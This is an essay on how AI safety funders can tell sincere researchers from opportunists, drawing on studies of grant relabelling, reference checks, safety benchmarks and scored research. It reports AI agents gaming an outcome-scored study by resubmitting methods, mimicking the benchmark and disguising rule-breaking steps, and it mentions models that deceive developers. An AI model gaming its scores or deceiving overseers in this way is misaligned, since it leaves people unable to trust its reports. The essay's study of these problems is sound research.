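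Applicants can also see which answers an employer wants. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) found that job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people who had no job at stake. Exaggeration probably explains most of the difference, but some of it may be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs.

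Suppose an opportunist and a sincere researcher are equally conscientious, but the opportunist exaggerates enough to raise his test score by half a standard deviation, while the researcher answers candidly. If the pass mark is the average score of candid applicants, the opportunist has a 69 per cent chance of passing, compared with 50 per cent for the researcher, so the test would select for willingness to exaggerate.

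A questionnaire on AI risk would be even easier to fake, because applicants could find the expected answers on the funder's website. An applicant might have to give the probability that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, or say whether they would leave a project that turned out to increase the danger. Sincere people disagree about the probability, and everyone knows they should say they would leave. Hanna and Wang likewise learned more from how people behaved with real money at stake than from their stated attitudes.

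### References

Unlike an interview, a reference can provide the observations of someone who has known the applicant for years. A former colleague may know whether the applicant worked on AI safety before anyone would pay for it, or first mentioned it in the month a large grant programme opened. Of the usual tools, references offer the best chance of learning about motive. They also provide moderate evidence of ability and reliability. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives reference checks a validity of 0.26, but Sackett and colleagues have criticised older estimates, which is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

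An opportunist gets past reference checks by choosing his own referees. Suppose he has ten former colleagues, each with a 30 per cent chance of vouching for his commitment, and he knows which of them would. There is an 85 per cent chance that at least two would, and he can name those two. If the grantmaker picks two of the colleagues instead, the chance that both will vouch for him is only about 9 per cent. A sincere researcher whose ten colleagues each have an 80 per cent chance of vouching for her would get two good references almost 100 per cent of the time if she chose the referees, and 64 per cent of the time if the grantmaker did.

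| Who picks the two referees | Sincere researcher gets two good references | Opportunist gets two good references | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Almost 100% | 85% | 1.2 |
| The grantmaker | 64% | 9% | 7 |

Two good references are therefore strong evidence of commitment when the grantmaker chooses the referees, but almost no evidence when the applicant does. But a grantmaker who required both references to be good would turn away more than a third of sincere researchers, so it would be better to ask why a referee has doubts than to count the good references.

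These numbers assume that the colleagues' opinions are independent, which is optimistic in a small field where people repeat what they have heard about one another. A referee may also depend on the same funder, or want the applicant off his team. Many referees know only the applicant's output, so the supervisor of the professor who relabels image recognition could honestly praise his work. A newcomer from another country may have no referee whom the grantmaker knows, whether or not she is sincere.

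Useful questions are about things the referee saw, such as what the applicant did with a free month or whether she reported a result that undermined her own project. Phoning the referee also avoids relying on a letter that a language model wrote for a busy professor to sign.

### Paid trial tasks

In a trial task, the applicant does a small piece of the work before the funder decides. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers who can no longer rely on written proposals use live tests for valuable jobs, or hire someone for the first 10 per cent of a job and see how it goes. For a year's grant of $150,000, 10 per cent would be about five weeks and $15,000.

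A trial mainly tests ability. It shows whether the applicant can get an experiment to run, notice a mistake and explain the result, all of which applicants can exaggerate in an application. A short trial can still mislead, as the validity of 0.33 for work samples suggests, perhaps because people work differently when they know someone is judging them. If an AI model can do the task unaided, the funder learns little about the applicant unless the applicant has to explain his choices in conversation.

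An able opportunist can pass a trial by doing good work, and the grant gives him a reason to. The funder learns more about motive if the task leaves the applicant some choice. Suppose the applicant can choose between a dull question that would show whether a safety method fails and another question about the same model that would make an attractive paper. Choosing the dull question and being able to explain why is only weak evidence that the applicant shares the funder's aims, because a shrewd opportunist may guess what the funder hopes to see, and a sincere researcher may believe that the attractive question matters more.

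An unpaid trial favours people with savings, much like the year of low-paid work in the theory of signals, while a generous fee attracts people who only want five weeks' pay. Whatever the fee, people with full-time jobs may be unable to take part, including the engineer the funder would most like to recruit.

### Staged grants

To limit the cost of a bad decision, a funder can also pay for the first few months of a grant as a trial and continue only if the work goes well. Suppose she supports 100 projects at $100,000 each, and 30 of them are bad. If she pays everything at the start, she spends $3 million on bad projects. If she pays $20,000 first, then reviews the work and stops funding 60 per cent of the bad projects and 10 per cent of the good ones, she spends $1.56 million on bad projects. Seven good projects also lose the rest of their funding.

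Those figures assume that bad work looks bad at the review. If all 30 bad projects belong to able opportunists who meet every milestone, the review stops only 10 per cent of them, the same share as for good projects. The funder then spends $2.76 million on them, saving 8 per cent. Staging therefore protects her much less against people who do the wrong work well than against people who cannot do the work.

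A review after the first stage of a grant could deter opportunists from applying only if the first stage left them worse off and they expected to fail the review. Suppose an opportunist gives up $10,000 of better-paid work to complete the first stage, and the rest of the grant is worth $60,000 to him. He will apply as long as he thinks his chance of passing is above one in six. He can then pass by working hard and replying promptly until the last payment arrives, so apart from ability, the review mostly tests persistence.

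Small early grants sometimes lead to much larger ones. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes $143,000 that four of its regrantors gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This example shows that an early grant can find a promising group. Because Manifund chose it for a fundraising appeal, it doesn't show how often that happens or how many opportunists the same programme funded.

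Staging also has drawbacks for sincere applicants. A researcher with a mortgage may not leave a permanent job for three months of guaranteed pay. Short stages favour projects that produce something to show by the review date, and work on a difficult question may yield nothing in that time. The funder also has to judge every project at least twice. If the second review is a formality, staging merely delays the payment, and Coefficient Giving already lacks the staff to recheck its grantees every few months.

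## What happened when other sciences received targeted money

AI safety funders have only recently had large sums to spend on one subject. Medical research agencies and foreign aid donors have spent such sums for decades, and their records list who applied, what they proposed and what they did with the money. Economists have used these records to study whether people who take money for a new subject really switch their work to it.

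### The price of a new topic

NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also issues calls for work on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. A typical call sets aside $2 million to $3 million. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using a formula that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. Two texts score highly if both often mention the same rare topics. He then paired scientists with calls, which gave 20.2 million pairs, and checked who had applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He used these choices to estimate how much a scientist's chance of applying rose with similarity and with the money on offer, allowing for the number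 of rivals the scientist could expect. Comparing the two effects gives the extra money needed to offset a given drop in similarity between a call and a scientist's earlier work.

Scientists needed a fourfold increase in expected funding to make up for moving one standard deviation further from their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which put the increase at $1 million a year.

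One standard deviation is a modest change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), the monkey relative of HIV, would be about one standard deviation less similar. She would need four times the expected funding to find the SIV project as attractive as the dengue project.

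Changing fields is hard partly because of equipment, since a single piece of laboratory apparatus often costs over $100,000. Scientists' specialised knowledge is also less useful in another field, and they like the work they already do. Gautheron (2023) likewise found that the effort of learning affects how scientists move between topics. Scientists with more diverse networks changed topics more, while those whose networks gave them more power kept steadier agendas.

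NIH's targeted calls changed what the winners worked on. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a comparison of applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

A funder who wants a particular piece of research may be content even if the scientists later return to their old subjects. Myers found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue them are more productive. But an AI safety funder who wants to recruit people for the long term would be disappointed if most of them went back. Their return would not prove that they were opportunists, since a sincere researcher may also leave when the money for her topic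 runs out.

### Why relabelling is tempting

When changing topic is expensive, a researcher can save a lot by changing only the description of his work. Suppose a grant is worth $100,000 to him. Changing topic would cost him $60,000 in retraining and lost papers, and relabelling his current project would cost $5,000. If he changes topic and wins the grant, he gains $40,000. If he relabels, he gains $95,000 if the funder doesn't notice and loses $5,000 if she does and rejects him. Relabelling is better for him unless she would catch him more than 55 per cent of the time.

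Doubling the value of the grant to $200,000 lowers that figure to about 28 per cent, because he then has more to lose by being caught. So larger grants can encourage real changes of topic, but only if the funder can recognise relabelled work. If the funder never catches anyone, relabelling leaves him better off than changing topic, however large the grant is. A sincere researcher is less tempted to relabel because she wants to work on the new topic anyway, so she gives up less by changing.

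A funder could also reduce the temptation by paying scientists to change the focus of their laboratories. Myers knew of no grant with that sole purpose. Funders almost always expect research and papers in return, which favours people already doing similar work, because they can start at once.

### Aid projects with a climate label

Foreign aid offers unusually good data on relabelling, because donor governments label their own projects and researchers can compare the labels with the project descriptions. In 1998 the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, introduced a marker for projects that help to limit greenhouse gases. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked how 21 donor countries had used it between 1995 and 2008. (Some had begun using such markers early.)

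They searched the descriptions of 636,962 aid projects for keywords related to limiting climate change or adapting to it. They found over 30,000 possible matches for limiting it and over 50,000 for adapting to it. They then checked the matches by hand and threw out most of them because the keyword had appeared in an unrelated context. Finally, they looked again at 8,854 projects that donors had labeled but their own search had not confirmed. They counted a label as wrong only if the description made the error obvious.

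Donors had marked 10,414 projects as climate aid:

| What the description showed | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clear link to limiting climate change or adapting to it | 4,321 | 41% |
| No link | 3,226 | 31% |
| Too little information to tell | 2,867 | 28% |

The marker officially covered only efforts to limit climate change, but just 27 per cent of the marked projects clearly met that definition. Roberts and colleagues (2008) had found a similar figure, about 25 per cent, from a random sample of 115,000 aid projects.

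Many of the mistakes were probably innocent. Belgium had marked a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo as climate-related, along with a festival of films about love. The United States had marked almost all of its wildlife protection projects. Donors also failed to mark 12,238 projects that were linked to climate change, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to look green. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political conditions in the donor country influenced the labels even after they allowed for what each project did, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce. In the version they published a year later, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011) attribute it to aid agencies wanting to benefit from the public's support for climate policy.

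Later checks reached similar conclusions. Germanwatch, an environmental organisation, examined a newer marker for projects that help countries adapt to climate change, and also found inconsistencies. Only one of the four possible causes it listed was political; the others were hurried coding and two kinds of unclear definition. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, the share of individual governments' aid that carries a climate marker has risen from 7 to 27 per cent since 2009. Some of that growth must reflect new projects, but the Center for Global Development (2020), a think tank, argued that much of the recent increase in aid marked as limiting climate change came from relabelling.

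Computers can do some of this checking. Roberts, Weissberger and Peratsakis (2010) trained a program on a sample of projects that people had already coded, then used it to classify the whole aid database. An AI safety funder could classify past grants in the same way and compare the results with what grantees called their work. A program applies the same rule to every project, but it also learns the coders' mistakes, and it cannot make up for a missing description. The 28 per cent of projects with too little information suggests that funders who ask for only 300 words may not get enough detail to classify a grant.

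Aid agencies are only loosely comparable to grant applicants. An agency that labels a film festival as climate aid is trying to impress voters or filling in a form hastily, and no reviewer uses the label to decide whether to fund the festival. Grantmakers read proposals before paying, so they should catch the most absurd cases, but they are less likely to catch the equivalent of the wildlife projects, which did have some connection to the environment.

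### How scientists describe adapting

Scientists who depend on grants can adapt their research to funders in ways that fall between a real change of topic and a false label. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them rely more on outside money. They had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research to them, which differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. Laudel concluded that adapting to funders affects the content and quality of research.

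Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, later sorted such responses into four groups. Researchers may try to change the funding environment, look for money in different ways, change how they use what they have, or adapt the research itself. A physicist who wins a grant for one project and quietly spends part of it on another would belong in the third group. His proposal could describe the first project accurately, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it.

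*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares biomedical researchers at a Danish public university who had benefited from private funding in research centres with others who had lost out in an ordinary department. As competition grew and money became concentrated on fewer specialities, researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work.

These interviews cannot show how many proposals are misleading, and scientists may prefer to say they had no choice. But the people interviewed were working scientists trying to keep their research going. A funder who assumes that only opportunists describe their work misleadingly will misjudge many applicants, especially those with no other source of money.

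### Whether reviewers can predict results

The largest studies of expert reviewers test how well they predict a grant's productivity, not whether they notice when a project doesn't fit its label. NIH panels give each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best, and NIH generally funds applications in order of score.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It compared grants in the same field and year, and controlled for the applicant's publications, career stage, earlier grants and institution. Grants with review scores about ten points worse had 15 per cent fewer citations and 7 per cent fewer papers. Reviewers had therefore seen something in the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

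Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion about peer review scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with more citations than the median and another with fewer, the first had the better score only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

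The two results are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants that scored ten points worse received 96 fewer citations on average, a real difference across thousands of grants. But citations varied so much between grants, with a standard deviation of about 600, that the score is a poor predictor for any one of them. An agency that funds thousands of projects can benefit from a small average advantage, but a grantmaker choosing between two good proposals will hardly notice it. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, and that the scores have some value over their full range.

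Both studies cover only funded grants, which makes reviewers look worse at predicting results than they are. Suppose scores and results both follow bell curves, and scores explain 16 per cent of the variation in results among all applicants. If the funder supports only the top fifth, scores will explain 4 per cent of the variation among grantees, because their scores are similar. By the same reasoning, Fang and colleagues' 1 per cent would correspond to about 4 per cent among all applicants. That is still low, but nobody can check it directly, because rejected projects are usually not carried out in the form the reviewers saw.

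NIH also funded some applications whose scores missed the usual cut-off, and these made up 13 per cent of its main research grants from 2003 to 2007. If staff chose them because they saw merit that the panel had overlooked, these grants would do better than their scores predicted, and the scores would look less useful than they were. But NIH often gave such grants less money, which could make them do worse for reasons unrelated to the reviewers' judgement.

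In 2009, NIH used stimulus money to fund some applications that had narrowly missed out on regular grants. Their results show how some rejected projects would have done. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, found that these projects led to fewer papers on average than regular projects and had less impact. Gowder summarises a similar comparison of NIH grants to small health companies, in which 479 regular winners did about as well as 19 companies funded with stimulus money, or only slightly better. With just 19 companies in one group, that comparison could easily miss a real difference. Results from near misses are also weak evidence about applications that reviewers thought were hopeless.

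Reviewers struggle to rank good proposals, so Fang and colleagues suggest that they identify only the top fifth and let a lottery choose among them. New Zealand's Health Research Council already did this for one of its programmes. A lottery would save AI safety grantmakers time and give applicants less reason to polish a proposal that is already sound. An opportunist who reached the top fifth would have the same chance as everyone else there, though finer scoring would not stop the professor who relabels good work either.

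### Where the comparison breaks down

Relabelled work can still be useful. If a donor labels an already planned wind farm as climate aid, the wind farm still cuts emissions by the same amount, and the label misleads voters only about how much of the aid is new. But relabelled AI research could be harmful if it mainly makes models more capable.

Changing topic may also be easier in AI safety than in medicine. The NIH applicants whose results Myers compared had won their first major NIH grant about eight years earlier, on average, and many had laboratories built around one line of work. A 24-year-old programmer has much less to give up, and a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and methods to study the safety of a model. For people like these, really changing topic may take little more effort than falsely labeling their work as safety research, so the medical evidence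 probably applies better to established professors.

Established sciences also agree more on what counts as success. Researchers can test whether a vaccine protects monkeys from a virus, and engineers can estimate how much carbon dioxide a wind farm saves. AI safety researchers disagree about which lines of work would reduce the risk from systems that do not exist yet. Two competent people classifying the same proposal could understand exactly what the applicant planned to do and still disagree about whether it counted as AI safety research.

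## Judging the work instead of the person

If a funder could measure how much a project reduced the risks of AI, she would hardly need to know the researcher's motives. In the 2022 forum debate about opportunists, one participant imagined members of Congress who backed a pandemic prevention bill they didn't believe in, in return for donors' money. If the bill passed, the donors would get what they wanted. Another compared this to buying a pizza, where a customer who gets the right toppings doesn't mind whether the seller cares about her diet.

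The same participant pointed out that a politician could also write a speech to please donors and then vote as he had always intended. That would be relabelling, like the aid projects with a climate label. Donors could catch him because votes are public, just as a customer can see the toppings. A funder of AI safety research needs an equally clear way to tell whether she got what she paid for.

### Do safety scores measure safety?

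Researchers often report their results as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. They call it "safetywashing" when improvements in capability are presented as progress on safety. One cause they name is that researchers frame their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers.

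They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the tests on the same scale, they calculated the weighted sum of test scores that varied most between models. This sum accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

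| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
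| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely with capability. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models tended to do worse, so a researcher could not expect to improve those scores just by making a model more capable. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

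TruthfulQA shows how a plausible safety test can measure capability instead. It has 817 questions that invite popular mistakes. A question of this type might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick the true answer, and more capable models know more true answers. Ren and colleagues found that scores had a 0.70 correlation with capability even among models without chat training, which might have been expected to repeat the myths in their training data. If a grantee's model improves from 50 to 65 per cent on TruthfulQA, it may have become more honest or just better informed. A test of honesty would have to establish what the model believes and then check whether it says something else under pressure.

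The way researchers calculate a score can cause the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. A model that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90 per cent of the time is overconfident, but scores 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better score because it is more accurate. A grantee who reported Brier scores for two models could therefore present a gain in accuracy as a gain in calibration.

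These correlations compare different models, whereas many grantees take one model and try to improve it. A funder can ask for safety scores from the same model before and after the work, which rules out gains from switching to a larger model. She can also ask for general test scores to check whether the extra training made the model more capable. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will follow such rules voluntarily, because an earlier group working on image recognition gradually stopped following them. A funder has more power than a research community because she can make the comparison a condition of payment.

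### Useful work that also raises capability

Work that makes models more capable may still reduce risk. For example, supervising AI systems that are better than people at science may require methods that also help those systems answer scientific questions. Ren and colleagues mention this argument and reply that current benchmarks don't isolate the part that matters for safety. They add that if a safety property improves as models become more capable, it will probably improve without special effort, so researchers should work on problems that will persist.

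That reply concerns where the next grant would do the most good, and it depends on the improvement coming early enough. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, likewise expects companies to work hard to check AI systems' work, for commercial reasons. A funder who agrees may decide to leave such projects to the companies. But she can't conclude that the applicant is an opportunist, because a proposal that looks like ordinary machine learning research may come from someone who sincerely thinks that supervision is the most urgent problem.

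### What later checks found

Follow-up studies suggest further problems with benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, one measure of social bias, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of BBQ two years earlier, yet Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

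Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether each is safe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 out of 1. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A funder who paid by this score would reward a grantee for submitting that program. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones gives a better measure, because the program then scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

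Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample of models can be misleading. One of their R-Judge measures had a correlation of 0.85 with a test of general knowledge across nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so some of their correlations might also change with a larger sample. Today's models are also far more capable than the ones they tested.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that their designers have overlooked decades of knowledge about measuring risk in other industries. An accurate score may still be a poor guide to harm outside the test.

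### Can funders recognise good alignment work?

Benchmarks test today's models, while many AI safety researchers worry mainly about later ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed that funders cannot tell good AI alignment work from bad. He wrote that the field cannot recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. He argued that researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed because they can then publish a paper and get funded, while someone who tries a harder problem will probably have only a failure to report.

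Yudkowsky also doubted that funders could solve this by paying $5 million each to people with brilliant records in other fields. Those people made their names in fields where anyone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. They would probably not know what the real difficulties of AI alignment are, and the funders could not correct them. His argument also applies to sincere researchers, since they need papers and grants too.

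Yudkowsky's main technical reason is that developers will get only one attempt at controlling an AI system capable of killing everyone. They will have to develop their methods on weaker systems and hope the methods still work on that one. He expects many problems to appear only in stronger systems, perhaps several at once after a sudden jump in ability. For example, a system that understood its situation might behave well to deceive its developers.

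The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to the most tractable research. He also agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but thought they could learn a great deal from experiments before then. He expects developers to keep training AI systems as the systems gradually become more capable, so no method would have to carry over from weak systems to strong ones in one huge step. Researchers can also study deception in advance, for example by deliberately producing it in weaker models.

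Christiano added that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. If so, grantmakers could judge alignment research that they could not have done themselves. In online discussions, sceptics answered that checking is easy in fields such as mathematics because people there have precise definitions of what they are looking for, and that AI alignment does not yet have such definitions.

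For a funder, the disagreement is about whether a method's success on today's models is evidence that it will work on later ones. Suppose she has supported 100 methods, of which 20 would work on a dangerous future system. If Christiano is right, 80 per cent of those 20 and 30 per cent of the rest might pass tests on current models. Then 40 methods pass, of which 16 would work, so passing raises a method's chance of working from 20 to 40 per cent. If Yudkowsky is right about the problems that matter most, half of each group might pass. Methods that pass would then be no more likely to work than methods that fail, so grantees' results would not help the funder judge them.

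Each new generation of models provides some evidence, because researchers can see whether a method that worked on the last generation still works. But a commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggested that progress could be gradual and predictable until AI systems can do research on their own, and then jump to superintelligence. In that case, a long run of successes would be weak evidence of what happens after the jump.

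### Prizes and retrospective funding

Yudkowsky was slightly more hopeful about credibly promising to pay a lot of money afterwards to anyone who produced good work. A funder could do this by offering a prize for a result she describes in advance, such as a method that reliably finds hidden goals in a model. She could also fund work retrospectively, once it has proved useful, whether or not anyone asked for it.

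Suppose a sincere researcher has a 30 per cent chance of winning a prize if she spends a year on the problem, at a cost of $100,000 in lost pay and computing. On average, she will gain only if the prize is above about $333,000. The professor who relabels his work on image recognition has a 2 per cent chance, but entering costs him only $5,000 because he would do the project anyway. If the prize is $400,000, both will enter. The funder will have to read the professor's entry but will probably not have to pay him. An opportunist who solves the problem will also be paid, but the funder has no reason to mind.

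Prizes work this way only if the judges can recognise a solution. If relabelled work impressed them 30 per cent of the time, the professor would be as likely to win as the sincere researcher, at a twentieth of the cost. Paying later gives the judges more evidence, but they still need good judgement. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once purely theoretical. A funder could pay the people whose early ideas held up. But if the decisive evidence is the behaviour of a dangerous AI system, it may come too late for the funder to pay anyone.

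The researcher also has to support herself for a year, with a 70 per cent chance of winning nothing. A prize therefore favours people with savings, as does the year of low-paid work discussed earlier. An investor could pay her $100,000 in return for the $400,000 prize if she wins, and would receive $120,000 on average. But the investor then has to decide whom to back, which is the same problem the grantmaker had. Because his own money is at stake, he will look carefully at her ability and at the judges' tastes, but he has little reason to care whether she is sincere.

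A prize also doesn't penalise harm. Someone who failed to win but published a way to remove a model's safeguards would lose only the time and money they spent entering. A researcher who showed that a popular safety method doesn't work would get nothing unless the funder had asked for that.

### Scoring ideas from 28 researchers

A funder can also set a task and score whatever people submit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, scoring ideas from 28 human researchers and methods that AI agents developed. The human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the problems in the study. They received $150 an hour for up to eight hours to propose a training method to make a model less prone to a fault such as deception or sycophancy. They submitted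 30 ideas covering seven faults.

Chen and colleagues implemented each idea themselves, trained a small model with it three times and measured the result on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score on a benchmark from 40 to 70 per cent gets 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A method that does not improve the model's score on every benchmark therefore gets an overall score of zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability. The calculation does not consider the proposer's reasons for working on AI safety.

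For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero and also passed the test of general ability. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans had one attempt. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, the results suggest that experience and a relevant publication don't guarantee that a researcher's next idea will work, even on a problem she knows well.

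Scoring by outcome also invites cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a step that broke the rules. A human grantee could use the same tricks. If he ran one method ten times and reported only the best result, his score would rise by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. To make cheating harder, Chen and colleagues had agents describe each method before seeing its result, scored the results with a separate program, and kept one benchmark secret.

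One of their safeguards, a test of general ability, would not catch safetywashing because it rules out methods that make a model less capable but not those that make it more capable. This matters little when each method gets half an hour of training on one chip. A funder scoring a year's work would have to check for both gains and losses in general ability.

The best methods also worked on the secret benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is some evidence for Christiano's view that results carry over, but the original models were tiny by current standards, and even the larger ones were nothing like the systems that worry Yudkowsky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Agents also cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has discovered.

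### Where funders still have to judge the person

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Outcome scoring suits this work if the number measures the right thing. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science. A funder can have someone repeat the experiment or test the theory's predictions, but she will still need experts to say whether the question was worth asking. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging this kind of science, and he thinks much of alignment research belongs to it.

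He calls the remaining work conceptual. It includes identifying new ways AI could cause harm, criticising plans that nobody can test yet, and arguing that a system is safe enough to use. People can check such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often still disagree afterwards. Funders face a similar problem with much policy research, and with grants to start organisations that have no projects yet.

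Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. If a colleague has good evidence that a researcher is honestly trying to get the right answer, he has a reason to trust her work even where he can't check every step. Carlsmith expects evidence about the process to matter more when the work itself is harder to judge. By the same reasoning, a funder who pays for a lower rate of successful jailbreaks can largely ignore the researcher's motives, but one who pays for two years of thinking about threats that nobody has observed has good reason to care about them.

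AI may move more human researchers into work that is hard to check. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If agents take over the work that a benchmark can score, funders will have less reason to pay people to do it. Chen and colleagues expect humans to choose or build the benchmarks and refine the agents' methods. An opportunist who built benchmarks could choose faults that are easy to fix, and every later method would then score well.

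## What became of people and projects that were funded

A funder who backs people on trust can check a few years later what they did with the money. If the funder judged applicants well, most of those who got grants should still be working on AI safety, and many of their projects should have produced useful results. Public follow-ups of AI safety grants mainly record output and jobs, so they are only indirect evidence of sincerity.

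### An early review of grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, evaluated 23 of 28 grants that the fund made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He skipped the other five, worth $195,000 in total, because of possible conflicts of interest. For each of the 23, he briefly searched Google, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, then judged how the project had turned out compared with what the fund could have expected. By then, the grantees had been given at least two years to produce something.

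| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 projects, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. If the six obscure projects also did, the share would be 74 per cent. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

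Sempere published his reasoning for only two grants. One gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment and whose average audience per video later grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, though he didn't know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The other gave $50,000 to a community centre in Moscow, and he relied largely on the organiser's own account to rate it. He showed the full list of ratings to some of the fund's managers but kept it private because a mistaken rating could hurt the person it was about. Outsiders therefore cannot check the other 21 ratings.

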